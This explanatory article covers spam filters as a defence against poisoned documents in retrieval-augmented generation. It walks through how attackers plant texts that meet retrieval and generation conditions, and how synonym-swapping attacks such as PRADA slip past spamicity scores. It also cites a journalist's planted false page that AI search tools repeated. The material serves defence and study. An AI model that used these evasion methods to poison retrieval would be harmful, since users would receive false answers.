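# Spam detection as a defence against poisoned documents in retrieval corpora

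## Poisoned documents and the filters that look for them

Spam detection in document retrieval means scoring documents for signs of manipulation, then removing or demoting the ones that score badly. Search engines needed it first, because web publishers found that they could raise a page's ranking by repeating the words people search for. This is called keyword stuffing or term spamming, and Google defines it in its spam policies as filling a page "with keywords or numbers in an attempt to manipulate rankings". The same weakness now matters for chatbots and AI search tools, because many of them fetch documents and write replies from them. Anyone who can put a document where such a system will find it has some chance of changing the reply.

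This arrangement is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A research team at Facebook, now Meta, introduced it in 2020 to give language models facts that were missing from their training data or had gone out of date. A poisoned document is one that somebody has planted or altered so that the system retrieves it for chosen questions and answers them differently. A spam filter can be used to try to catch such a document before it reaches the language model, and it takes fewer resources than many other defences.

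### From question to answer

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) give the example of an attacker who might want the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" to get the false answer "Tim Cook". The system that receives this question searches a retrieval corpus, a collection of documents such as Wikipedia articles, news stories or a company's internal files, which software has already cut into passages. In *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off in passage length, since a long passage blurs its topic and a short one can lose its meaning. One corpus that Zou and colleagues attacked held 2,681,468 clean texts.

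A component called the retriever scores the passages against the question and returns the best few, often five. The system puts those passages into a prompt with the question, and the language model writes its answer from them. Nothing else in the corpus reaches the model. Many systems add a re-ranking step before building the prompt. A fast retriever narrows millions of documents to a small set of candidates, and a slower, more thorough model re-ranks them. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (2025), a survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, treats this as the usual design.

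Retrievers differ in what they compare. Word-matching retrieval counts the words that question and passage share and gives the most weight to rare ones. The classic weight is TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency), a word's frequency in a document multiplied by a measure of its rarity across the corpus. In a common version,

TF-IDF = (times the word occurs in the document) × log(documents in the corpus ÷ documents containing the word).

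If 100 passages in a corpus of one million contain the word "groundhog", the word's rarity is log(10,000) = 4, using logarithms to base 10. A passage that uses the word three times therefore scores 12 for it. If every passage contains the word "the", its rarity is log(1) = 0, so it adds nothing to a passage's score however often it appears. BM25, another standard word-matching method, works similarly, but each further repetition of a word adds less to the score.

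In dense retrieval, a neural network called an encoder turns the question and every passage into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent meaning. The encoder is trained to give texts on the same subject similar embeddings. The retriever then measures how close the question's embedding is to a passage's, often by the cosine of the angle between them. If embeddings had only two numbers, a question's might be (0.8, 0.6) and a passage's (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so the cosine is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, a close match. A passage at (−0.6, 0.8) would score 0.

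Word matching gives the passage "Sam Altman leads the company behind ChatGPT" almost no score for the query "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" because the two share no informative word, while a good dense retriever can rank it near the top. Mu and colleagues report that hybrids of the two methods have become mainstream, so exact wording still affects ranking even in systems that rely largely on embeddings.

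### The two conditions a poisoned document must meet

Getting a text into the corpus is often easy. The routes Zou and colleagues list are malicious edits to Wikipedia, fake news posts, websites set up for the purpose, and insiders with access to a company's files. They cite an earlier study's estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. An attack on a handful of questions needs far fewer documents.

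Once a poisoned document is in the corpus, it must meet two conditions for the attack to work. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025), a paper on defences inside the retriever, uses Zou and colleagues' names for them. The retrieval condition is that the retriever returns the document for the target question. The generation condition is that the document, once in the prompt, leads the model to the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues' test for the generation condition is whether the model gives the false answer when the poisoned text is its only context. If it does, they reason, it is also more likely to do so when other passages are in the context.

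A poisoned document works only if the retriever returns it and its text misleads the model. Zou and colleagues point to earlier work by Zhong and colleagues, who produced strings of meaningless characters that retrievers returned for many kinds of questions. Such a string gets into the prompt but contains no false claim for the model to repeat. A well-written false article could mislead the model, but not if forty better-matching passages keep it out of the prompt.

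A poisoned passage also has to outrank the clean passages on the same subject, which is harder when many good ones exist. There are thousands about the head of a famous company, but there may be none on an obscure topic.

Poisoned documents must meet the retrieval condition, which can leave a pattern that a spam filter can detect. No text is closer to a question than the question itself, whether the retriever matches words or compares embeddings. Copying the question's wording is therefore an easy and dependable way to get a document ranked highly, even for an attacker who knows nothing about the retriever. As Zou and colleagues note, a bare copy of the question would meet the retrieval condition but fail the generation condition, so the document must also contain the false claim. The resulting document uses the question's rare words more often than a normal writer would, and TF-IDF measures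 that excess. Liu and colleagues even write that old-fashioned web spamming can considerably change neural retrievers' rankings but poses no real threat because it is so easy to detect.

That conclusion applies only to crude spam. Dense retrieval ranks passages by closeness in meaning, and a passage can be close in meaning to a question without repeating its words. Crude attacks tend to overuse question words, but the two conditions don't require this.

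### Scores, thresholds and errors

A filter gives each document a score and flags the document if the score is at or above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the filter removes a document that scores 0.83 but keeps one that scores 0.79. Spamicity, the spam score central to this subject, ranges from 0 to 1 and is calculated using TF-IDF.

Perplexity, the other common score, measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model assigns a probability to each word based on the words before it, and perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities. If every word in a passage had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. "The groundhog saw its shadow" has a lower perplexity than "shadow the its groundhog saw". The perplexity filter that Liu and colleagues describe removes any document that scores above a set value.

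Either score can flag a document that the other misses. A sentence pasted in five times is easy to predict after the first time, so its perplexity may well be low even though its TF-IDF total is unusually high. Garbled text with no repeated words can have high perplexity but an ordinary TF-IDF total.

Two rates describe how well a filter performs at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacked documents that it flags, such as 70% if it flags 70 out of 100. The false-positive rate is the share of clean documents that it flags, such as 2% if it flags 20 out of 1,000. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never lower them, and a filter that flags every document detects every attack, so a detection rate is close to meaningless without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

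*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports both the detection rate and the false-positive rate of its filter, though under other names. The filter groups the retrieved passages by meaning and discards a suspiciously tight group, rather than using a spam score. Jiao, Wei and colleagues planted five poisoned passages per question, taken from material that Zou and colleagues had released. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, the filter removed all of the retrieved poisoned passages and 3% of the clean ones. On MS MARCO, which is drawn from real web searches, it removed 95% of the poisoned passages and 10% of the clean ones. With the same settings, the filter removed about three times the share of clean passages on MS MARCO as on HotpotQA, which is a reason not to treat any single false-positive rate as a property of the filter alone.

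Researchers who design attacks also run spam detection on their own texts to show that they look natural. Liu and colleagues list spamicity, perplexity, grammar checkers and human judges as the usual tests. A good part of the evidence on spam filters therefore comes from people whose attack looks better when the filter fails. This affects which attacks and thresholds get published, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

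### Where a filter can sit

An ingestion filter scores each document once, before the system adds it to the corpus. Mu and colleagues describe perplexity screening of this kind, in which abnormal passages never get indexed. Flagged documents can go to a human for review. Because the filter runs without access to the user's question, it can detect that a text repeats some rare words unusually often, but not that they are the words of a question somebody is about to ask.

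A sweep of the whole corpus scores everything already stored, including documents that came in before the filter existed, and it can compare documents with one another. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) includes a similar stage, which filters documents before retrieval by how they cluster and how their content relates. A later stage checks the retrieved passages for contradictions. On the corpus of 2,681,468 texts, even a 1% false-positive rate would mean flagging roughly 26,800 clean documents to find, say, five planted ones. The entrance filter has the same problem, but its false positives are spread out over time.

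The remaining place for a filter is between the retriever and the language model, where it handles only the passages returned for one question. Jiao and colleagues put theirs here because, they argue, checking the trustworthiness of every document beforehand is impractical when corpora are large or change all the time. This argument is convincing for a check that needs a language model or a fact-checker for every document, but much less so for a spam score, which needs little more than word counts.

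The better argument for filtering after retrieval is that the filter can compare each passage with the query. *InceptionRAG* (2026) describes one such filter, FilterRAG, and tests an attack against it. FilterRAG relies on the observation that poisoned passages often overlap too much with the query, in wording or meaning, and it drops passages above a set threshold. But clean passages are also retrieved because they overlap with the query. A threshold that rarely flags ordinary documents may therefore flag many retrieved ones, including some that the answer might have needed. The check also delays every answer.

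A system can filter at more than one point or run several filters in a row. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) tests its attack against a stack that starts with a light perplexity filter to remove the most garbled candidates, then runs more compute-intensive checks on the rest. The first filter in such a stack only has to thin out the obvious cases.

### Unnatural text and false text

A spam filter tests whether a document looks unnatural, but counting words cannot show whether the document is true. The filter can flag an accurate page, such as a plumber's page that names every suburb in the city three times, and may miss a false one written in plain prose because nothing about its wording is odd.

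Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, provided an example of a false page in February 2026. In an article reprinted by the Namibian Sun, he describes publishing a web page that ranked the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists and put himself first, citing a championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app, the AI summaries above Google's search results and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. Gizmodo later found that Google's summary no longer mentioned him and stated that no tech journalists were prominent in the sport. Nobody seems to have run a spam filter on the page, but it is hard to see what one would have flagged in a short article that kept to one topic and used the words of that topic.

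Germain's page also had almost no competition from other pages. That may matter as much as its style, judging by a test reported in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026). Researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite, and four of the tools cited it within a week. Their posts on other topics mostly had no effect. A possible reason is that an invented concept has no clean pages to compete with, but this is a guess.

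The rest of the pipeline does little to make up for the gap. Retrievers generally check relevance, not facts, as Mu and colleagues point out, and language models have trouble distinguishing false statements in their context from real knowledge. Readers of AI answers also have less information for judging a claim. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain observes that a search engine shows the page a claim came from, so people can discount a man who calls himself the world's greatest, while an AI answer only sometimes includes the link.

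Gizmodo reported that Google extended its definition of spam in May 2026 to cover attempts to manipulate the AI-written responses in its search. That definition depends on the publisher's intent, so it would cover a fluent lie written to steer an AI answer as well as a page of repeated keywords. A score computed from the text can detect intent only when it affects the wording.

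## The 2008 spamicity score and its test on web pages

*A Spamicity Approach to Web Spam Detection* (Zhou, Pei and Tang, 2008) proposed a way to score web pages for spam without first training a classifier. One of its formulas, utility-based term spamicity, requires only the words of a document and a measure of how rare each word is. Later researchers could therefore apply it to documents altered to fool neural retrievers and to poisoned RAG documents.

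### Why they wanted a score without training data

Most spam detectors of the time were classifiers, which learned to sort pages from examples that people had labelled as spam or normal. Zhou and colleagues doubted that anyone could get reliable labels. In their view, the difference between a spam page and a popular page is whether it deserves its popularity, which is often a matter of opinion. The web was also too large and growing too fast for any sample to represent it for long, and every new spamming trick would require new labelled examples.

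They also wanted a detector that could run outside a search engine, for example in a web browser that checks the links on the current page and warns the user which ones lead to spam. A browser has no stored copy of the web or map of its links, and the user won't wait long for a result.

The 2008 method therefore gave each page a spamicity score and let users set the threshold according to how much spam they would tolerate. The lack of examples is probably just as much of a problem for people protecting a retrieval corpus, since few organisations will have a stock of real poisoned documents to train on.

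### How the utility-based score works

Search engines ranked text with various forms of TF-IDF. A spammer can hardly change how rare a word is across the whole web, but can easily change how often it occurs on one page. According to Spirin and Han's *Survey on Web Spam Detection*, spammers either repeat the words of a few searches they want to target or fill the page with many different words to appear in as many searches as possible.

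The utility-based score measures how close a page comes to the highest TF-IDF total that its own words and length allow. The calculation first drops stop words, such as "the" and "of", leaving the keywords. Suppose the page has n distinct keywords, which occur l times in total. The first keyword occurs c₁ times and has rarity weight d₁, the second occurs c₂ times and has weight d₂, and so on.

A detector in a browser has no way of knowing which searches the page's owner had in mind. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat every keyword on the page as a target and give all of them equal importance. A keyword's frequency is its count divided by l, so the page's total is

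actual total = (c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ) ÷ l.

The next step is to find the highest total that a page with the same keywords and the same length could reach. Every keyword has to occur at least once, which uses up n of the l occurrences. Each of the remaining l − n occurrences adds the weight of whichever word it goes to, so the total is highest when all of them go to the rarest keyword. Moving an occurrence from any other word to the rarest one can never lower the total. The rarest keyword then occurs l − n + 1 times and every other keyword once:

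maximum total = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ + (l − n) × largest weight) ÷ l.

Dividing the first total by the second gives the score, and the two divisions by l cancel out:

utility-based term spamicity = (c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ) ÷ (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ + (l − n) × largest weight).

For example, a page might have five keywords that occur ten times in all and have weights of 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6. One occurrence of each keyword contributes 17. Giving the other five occurrences to the rarest word, which has a weight of 6, adds 5 × 6 = 30, so the maximum is 47. The table shows three ways to divide the ten occurrences among the keywords.

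| Counts for the weights 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 | Sum of count × weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 28 | 28/47 = 0.60 |
| 1, 1, 1, 2, 5 | 45 | 45/47 = 0.96 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 27 | 27/47 = 0.57 |

The top row resembles ordinary writing, in which common words recur and rare ones appear once. In the middle row, the rarest word makes up half the text, and the score is close to 1. The page in the bottom row is also stuffed, with one word filling six of its ten keyword occurrences, but that word is common, so the page scores lower than the ordinary page. Its sum of 27 is the lowest that these five keywords can produce in ten occurrences.

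This is a serious gap, because spammers often want to rank for common words. The 2008 tutorial *Data Mining Techniques for Web Spam Detection*, by Pei, Zhou and colleagues, illustrates spamming with a travel agency that adds "travel" to its page many times. Such a page would probably also contain much rarer words, such as the names of small resorts. Each extra "travel" would then raise the page's total far less than another mention of a resort would, and the score would stay low. The repetition still works, because the agency wants to rank well in searches for "travel" and has no interest in its total over all keywords.

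Zhou and colleagues say the assumption that a spammer wants to maximise the sum over all keywords may be "problematic", because people search for some words far more often than others. A search engine could look up those frequencies in its query logs, but a browser could not. After their test, they blamed the assumption for the utility-based score's weaker results.

### Short texts with few repeated words

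The formula has another flaw, which Zhou and colleagues do not discuss. If no keyword occurs more than once, then l equals n and no occurrences are left over. The maximum and the actual sum are then both equal to the sum of the weights, so the score is exactly 1, the highest possible, whatever the words are.

The ordinary sentence "Groundhogs hibernate in burrows from October until early spring" repeats no keyword and scores 1, more than the text above that used its rarest word for half of its length. A few repetitions lower the score only a little. With the five weights of the example and six occurrences instead of ten, the maximum is 23 and the lowest possible sum is 19, so every such text scores at least 0.83. A text with these five keywords needs at least nine keyword occurrences to score below 0.65, the threshold that worked best in the 2008 test.

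This matters less on a full web page. The 2008 test needed an average of 131 rarity lookups per page, so a typical page must have had well over a hundred distinct keywords. Ordinary prose of that length repeats many of its words. A long page that never repeats a keyword is likely to be a word list, so a score of 1 is reasonable for it. Spirin and Han describe spammers producing such lists to match as many searches as possible.

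RAG systems store passages that are often no longer than a paragraph, and some are only a sentence or two. Many clean passages of that size will repeat hardly any keywords. A filter could exempt texts with few repetitions, but then short poisoned passages would go unchecked.

The score is also 1 whenever all the keywords in a text are equally rare, however often each one occurs, because every arrangement of the words then gives the same total. It can fall below 1 only if some keywords repeat and the keywords differ in rarity. How much they differ depends on how rarity is measured.

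### Rarity with and without a logarithm

Zhou and colleagues omit the logarithm from the common TF-IDF formula and define a word's rarity as the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. In a corpus of one million passages, a word found in 100 of them has a weight of 10,000 instead of 4, and a word found in 10,000 has a weight of 100 instead of 2. The rarer word therefore weighs 100 times as much as the other, instead of twice as much.

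If one word is far rarer than all the others on a page, its weight swamps theirs. Suppose that it occurs c times. The top of the fraction is then roughly c times its weight, and the bottom is roughly l − n + 1 times its weight. The weight cancels out, which leaves

score ≈ c ÷ (l − n + 1).

This approximation is derived here from the formula and is not in the paper. It implies that the score depends almost entirely on a single word. For example, suppose a passage has 60 keyword occurrences and 40 distinct keywords. "Groundhog" occurs in 100 of the million passages in the corpus, and each of the other 39 keywords occurs in 10,000. The table gives the score from the full formula when the passage uses "groundhog" three times and when it uses it fifteen times.

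| Mentions of "groundhog" | Score with the plain ratio | Score with the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0.72 | 0.93 |

With a threshold of 0.65, the plain ratio flags only the stuffed passage and the logarithm flags both. The plain ratio gives the two passages scores that are further apart, which is an advantage as long as the stuffed word is the rarest one. If the passage contained a part number or a misspelling found nowhere else in the corpus, that word would set the maximum, and both passages would score close to 0 under the plain ratio.

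Later studies of attacks on retrieval use low thresholds, and the plain ratio may be why. If most documents contain a very rare word that they use only once or twice, most scores will be low, and a filter will need a low threshold to flag anything. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also states how it calculated rarity.

The best threshold in the 2008 test, 0.65, is hard to reconcile with a plain ratio. A page with one dominant rare word would have to devote about two thirds of its spare occurrences to that word to score so high. Some spam pages do that, but it is surprising that 0.65 would best separate spam from normal pages. The test software may have used a logarithm that the paper leaves out, which could explain the threshold, but nothing in the paper confirms this.

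Pei and colleagues give another version of TF-IDF in their tutorial's introduction to ranking. It applies a logarithm to the word's frequency in the document, to avoid giving "excessive weight to frequent terms", and divides by the number of documents that contain the word. Each further repetition of a word then adds less than the one before, so giving every spare occurrence to the rarest word would not always produce the highest total, and the formula for the maximum would have to change.

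### Signs of spam in other parts of a page

Because of their doubts about the utility-based score, Zhou and colleagues also developed a characteristics-based score. It combines six heuristics, which are simple measurements of things that spammers tend to do. Four of them measure keyword redundancy, the number of keywords in a piece of text divided by the number of distinct ones. They apply it separately to

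- the body of the page,
- the title,
- the meta tags, which are descriptions in the page's code that visitors don't see, and
- the anchor text, the clickable words of links on other pages that lead to this one.

The fifth heuristic is the share of the body's keywords that are invisible to readers, usually because the text has the same colour as the background. The sixth is the share of the web address that consists of keywords. Some search engines split addresses into words and used them for ranking, so spammers had a reason to write long addresses. One example address in Spirin and Han contains "laptops" three times.

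The six values first have to be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score then combines them with a formula based on the Minkowski distance, a general way of measuring distance that has an adjustable setting, γ:

characteristics-based term spamicity = ((H₁^γ + H₂^γ + … + H₆^γ) ÷ 6)^(1/γ).

Here H₁ to H₆ are the rescaled heuristics. With γ = 1, the formula gives their average, and a higher γ gives the largest values more influence. For example, if one heuristic is 0.9 and the other five are 0.3, the result is 0.40 with γ = 1 and 0.46 with γ = 2. Zhou and colleagues used γ = 2 and found that the choice of γ made little difference. They weighted all six heuristics equally because, without training data, they had no basis for preferring one over another.

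In the example with ten occurrences of five keywords, body redundancy is 10 ÷ 5 = 2 for all three pages, so it cannot separate the ordinary page from the stuffed ones. But unlike the utility-based score, it doesn't depend on which word a spammer repeats. It also gives a text without repetitions the lowest possible value instead of the highest, so the short groundhog sentence would cause no false alarm. Body redundancy is less reliable for long texts, because even a legitimate article keeps repeating words as it goes on.

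Most of the six heuristics need information that a retrieval corpus often lacks. Software that prepares documents for a RAG system commonly keeps only the plain text, which removes the meta tags and any sign that text was invisible. An internal report may have no web address and no incoming links. This is probably one reason later researchers took up the utility-based score, even though the characteristics-based score did better in the original test.

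The paper's third score, link spamicity, is a page's PageRank divided by the highest PageRank that the same number of supporting pages and links could produce. Search engines used PageRank to rate a page by the links it receives and the ratings of the pages they come from. Spammers responded by building link farms, groups of pages that exist to link to a page they want to promote. Normal pages gather links haphazardly and get less PageRank from them than they could, so a ratio near 1 suggests that somebody arranged the links on purpose. The score needs a network of linked pages, which a collection of separate passages doesn't have.

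### The test on UK web pages

Zhou and colleagues tested the three scores on *WEBSPAM-UK2006*, a collection of about 77.9 million pages that researchers at the University of Milan downloaded from the .uk domain in May 2006. *A reference collection for web spam* (Castillo, Donato and colleagues, 2006) describes it as the first public spam collection to include both the contents of pages and the links between them. Volunteers had judged some of the pages as "spam", "borderline" or "normal". Zhou and colleagues counted these votes as 1, 0.5 and 0 points and labelled each page by its average. They left out 176 borderline pages from the 8,415 labelled ones, and 767 of the remaining 8,239 (9.3%) were spam.

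To find out how rare each keyword was, they looked up its approximate number of results in a search engine. They estimated the size of the web by searching for "\*a\*". Both figures are rough, but a filter for a retrieval corpus could instead count exactly how many documents in the corpus contain each word.

On all three measures, pages with low scores were mostly normal and pages with high scores were mostly spam. The utility-based score worked best with a threshold of 0.65 and the characteristics-based score with a threshold of 0.76. The characteristics-based score was more accurate than the utility-based score and than each of its own six heuristics used alone. Link spamicity performed best, with a threshold of about 0.74.

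For comparison, the three researchers trained a decision tree, a classifier that sorts pages through a series of yes-or-no tests. It used ten content features that Ntoulas and colleagues had proposed in 2006, such as the number of words in the page and in its title. They split the pages into ten parts, trained the tree on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested each part once.

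The tree had a precision of 82.0% and a recall of 83.1%. Precision is the share of flagged pages that are spam, and recall is the detection rate. The tree did better than the utility-based score but worse than the characteristics-based one. The paper gives the precision and recall of its own scores only as curves, so the size of either gap is uncertain.

The tree's results imply a false-positive rate of about 1.9%. It must have caught about 637 of the 767 spam pages. For those to make up 82.0% of the flagged pages, it must also have flagged about 140 of the 7,472 normal pages. The precision is this high partly because almost one page in ten was spam. If only one page in a thousand were spam, and the detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, about 96% of the flagged pages would be normal. Poisoned documents may well be rarer than that in a large corpus.

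The comparison slightly favoured the spamicity scores. The tree had to classify pages it had not seen in training, while the researchers chose the best threshold for each score using the same pages on which they reported their results. This probably didn't distort the results much, because there were thousands of pages and only one number to choose for each score. The formulas need no labelled data, but the researchers needed labels to find that 0.65 and 0.76 were good thresholds, and those values may not suit another collection.

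It is also unclear whether each label describes a page or a website. Zhou and colleagues refer to labelled pages, but the maintainers of *WEBSPAM-UK2006* say that the volunteers labelled hosts, which are roughly whole websites. A spam website can contain pages with ordinary text, and one that relies on link farms may have no keyword stuffing at all. If pages took their labels from their websites, a term score could be accurate for a page's text and still be counted as wrong.

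Many of the sites labelled normal were also easy to classify. Every site in the domains for universities, schools, government, the health service and the police automatically received a "normal" vote, as did sites listed in the Open Directory Project, a hand-edited web directory. Small-business sites that honestly repeat their trade and town are harder to tell from spam, and a test with more of them might have produced more false positives.

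Another study of the same collection got much worse results from page content. In *Know your Neighbors* (2006), Castillo, Donato and colleagues gave a group of decision trees most of the features that Ntoulas and colleagues had used and several new ones. Using content alone, the trees detected 64.9% of spam hosts and wrongly flagged 3.7% of normal ones. Their F-measure, which combines precision and recall, was 0.683. Ntoulas and colleagues had reached 0.877 with a similar method on their own data. Average word length had separated spam from normal pages well in that data, but it was almost the same for both groups in the UK collection. Castillo and colleagues concluded that the text of the UK spam was much closer to normal text.

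The tree in the 2008 paper has an F-measure of about 0.83, well above the other study's 0.683, even though it used fewer features. The two studies used different selections from the collection, but that alone doesn't explain such a large gap. The gap is a reason to be cautious about the 2008 paper's exact ranking of the methods.

*Know your Neighbors* also gives some support to the doubt about treating all keywords as equally likely search terms. Its authors, some of whom worked at Yahoo, used a log of real searches to measure what share of a page's words were among the most frequent search terms. Judging by how the values were distributed, this share was one of the content features that best separated spam from normal hosts. The utility-based score lacks this kind of information.

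Zhou and colleagues got better results by combining link spamicity with the characteristics-based score. Their rule treated a page as normal only if each score was below its threshold. The best thresholds were 0.76 for links and 0.833 for terms, both higher than when each score was used alone, as expected when a page has two chances to be flagged by mistake. The combination was also less sensitive to the exact thresholds, which suggests that the two scores caught partly different pages.

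The more accurate of the two term scores took more work for a browser to compute. For an average page, the utility-based score required reading the page and looking up the rarity of 131 keywords. The characteristics-based score required no rarity lookups, but the software had to search for pages that linked to the target and read 23 pages in all.

### The OSD browser plug-in

Zhou and Pei (2009) turned the idea into a working program in *OSD*, an online spam detection system that ran as a browser plug-in. It gave each page the user opened a spamicity score, along with the statistics behind it. One module calculated link spamicity and another calculated term spamicity, using information from the web and from search engines, and the program combined the two results.

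For the term module, the paper describes only the utility-based score, not the characteristics-based one that had done better in 2008. Speed may have been one reason, since the utility-based score reads only one page, but the link module was slow anyway. In the 2008 test, even the faster way of calculating link spamicity needed an average of 57 searches for incoming links and 103 page retrievals for outgoing links to score one page. Zhou and Pei reported no new accuracy figures for the plug-in and did not explain how it combined the two scores.

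## Repeated query words against synonym changes: PRADA and its successors

Researchers later applied the utility-based spamicity score to attacks on neural ranking models, which learn from examples how to order search results by relevance. Search engines and RAG systems often use these models for re-ranking. In *PRADA*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) raised the rank of web documents by replacing some of their words with synonyms, then ran the score on the altered documents to see whether a spam filter would flag them. Several later attack studies repeated the check on their own texts.

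All of these attacks promote an existing document. They address only the retrieval condition and do not show whether the promoted text would mislead a language model.

### The test on MS MARCO documents

Wu and colleagues attacked a ranker based on BERT, a language model from Google, which they had trained further to judge relevance. The ranker re-ordered the top 100 results for each query from a collection of 3.21 million web documents. For each of 200 queries, they tried to raise the rank of nine documents, one from each band of ten positions between 11 and 100. They counted an attack as a success if the document rose by at least one place.

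The PRADA paper compared its attack with an older one, term spamming, on the same documents. Term spamming replaced 50 successive words, starting at a random point, with words from the query. PRADA could change up to 50 words but needed far fewer.

| | Repeated query words | PRADA's synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that rose | 93.1% | 96.7% |
| Words changed | 12.8% | 4.0% |
| Flagged at a threshold of 0.080 | 81.0% | 7.1% |
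| Flagged at 0.070 | 90.2% | 9.3% |
| Flagged at 0.060 | 96.2% | 13.9% |
| Flagged at 0.050 | 99.4% | 19.2% |

One document, a question-and-answer page about Japan's government, ranked 60th for the odd query "government does do". PRADA raised it to 35th with changes such as replacing "today" with "currently" and "useful" with "helpful". Term spamming raised it to 38th by putting a solid block of the three query words in the middle of the page.

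Fifty words make up 12.8% of a text of about 390 words, but documents in the collection average 1,129 words. The attacks were therefore probably run on shortened documents, since BERT accepts only a limited length of text. Wu and colleagues do not state whether they ran the spam score on the shortened text or on the whole document. The 50 words would make up a smaller share of a whole document and would probably raise its score less.

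The team also attacked passages, which average 58 words and are closer to what a RAG system stores. Term spamming raised the rank of 99.5% of the passages, compared with 91.4% for PRADA's synonym changes. But the team ran the spam score only on the longer documents, so there is no detection rate for passages, the kind of text on which the score is least reliable.

### Why a synonym barely moves the score

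A synonym is roughly as rare as the word it replaces, so the replacement doesn't change the document's actual TF-IDF total or its highest possible total much. But adding fifty repetitions of a few query words can greatly increase the actual total.

An invented document has 200 keyword occurrences and 120 distinct keywords, in a corpus of one million documents. Its rarest word occurs twice in it and appears in 100 documents in the corpus. Each of its other keywords appears in 10,000. The 2008 paper measures rarity as a plain ratio, which gives weights of 10,000 and 100 and a document score of 0.048. The table shows how different changes affect the score. In the last three rows, 50 occurrences of three new query words replace 25 ordinary keywords and 25 stop words.

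| Change to the document | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.048 |
| 16 words that occur once, each replaced by a synonym twice as rare | 0.050 |
| 16 repeat occurrences of words, each replaced by a different synonym twice as rare | 0.062 |
| 50 query words, each as common as the ordinary keywords | 0.041 |
| 50 query words, each ten times rarer than the ordinary keywords | 0.084 |
| 50 query words, each as rare as the rarest word | 0.50 |

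The value in the third row is higher than in the second because replacing a repeat with a new word leaves fewer spare occurrences, which lowers the maximum. The document still stays below a threshold of 0.08. Some of the queries may have consisted of common words, as in the fourth row, which could explain some of the 19% of stuffed documents that the filter missed at that threshold.

Synonyms can also lower the score. Swapping in a single word found in only ten documents of the corpus would cut it to 0.017.

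### The missing row for clean documents

Wu and colleagues ran the filter on both sets of altered documents but reported no results for the originals. The two attacks can still be compared because both started from the same documents, and repeating query words raises the score far more than swapping synonyms does. Without a false-positive rate, however, the test cannot show whether any of these thresholds would be usable.

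It is also impossible to tell whether the filter detected PRADA at all. Some or all of the 7.1% of documents it flagged at a threshold of 0.08 may have scored above that threshold before PRADA changed them.

If synonyms hardly change the spam score, the rates in PRADA's column roughly estimate the missing rates for clean documents. The filter would then flag about 7% of clean documents at a threshold of 0.08 and 19% at 0.05, or roughly 228,000 and 616,000 documents in this collection. This is only a guess, since synonyms can raise or lower the score. FlippedRAG, a later paper on an attack against RAG systems, does measure false positives on clean documents.

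The human check in the same paper does include originals. Three people judged a shuffled set of 1,080 documents, made up of 360 originals and the two altered versions of each. They judged 88% of the originals to be unattacked, along with 85% of PRADA's versions and 6% of the stuffed ones, so they suspected PRADA's versions only slightly more often than clean documents. PRADA's swaps did lose some of the original meaning, averaging 1.37 on a scale where 2 means that the meaning is fully intact and 1 that it is partly intact.

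### Three later attacks

Five of the six researchers who wrote PRADA also worked on the three studies that followed. In the first, *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2023), Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried to raise one document's rank for a whole group of related queries. A shoe seller, for example, might want a page to rank higher for both "shoes for running" and "hiking shoe". One version of their method, RELEVANT, adds five words at the start of the document, and the other replaces up to 50 words with synonyms. They tested it on 200 groups of 20 queries, using documents whose average rank was between 95 and 100.

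The second attack, RL-MARA, combines changes to single words, phrases and sentences, up to 25 words in all. In *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2024) used ratings from ChatGPT to keep the altered documents fluent and close to the originals. In the third study, *Attack-in-the-Chain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite parts of the document, again within 25 words, a method they called AttChain. The detection rates for RL-MARA and AttChain come from attacks on RankLLM, a ranker trained to imitate ChatGPT's rankings.

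All three studies used the utility-based score, with thresholds down to 0.02. The table gives the percentage of altered documents that the filter flagged.

| Study | Altered text | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELEVANT (2023) | 50 words replaced with query words | 67.6 | 78.3 | 88.9 | 97.1 |
| | 5 query words added | 24.7 | 35.9 | 56.3 | 80.2 |
| | RELEVANT, 5 words added | 6.4 | 12.2 | 20.8 | 38.3 |
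| | RELEVANT, synonyms | 4.5 | 8.0 | 14.6 | 25.6 |
| | PRADA | 11.2 | 18.4 | 30.5 | 50.5 |
| RL-MARA (2024) | 25 words replaced with query words | 40.3 | 53.4 | 76.3 | 94.5 |
| | RL-MARA | 6.2 | 10.6 | 20.2 | 40.3 |
| | PRADA | 13.4 | 22.6 | 40.1 | 64.2 |
| AttChain (2024) | 25 words replaced with query words | 39.2 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 90.1 |
| | AttChain | 6.3 | 11.2 | 19.4 | 38.2 |
| | PRADA | 12.3 | 23.5 | 39.7 | 61.3 |

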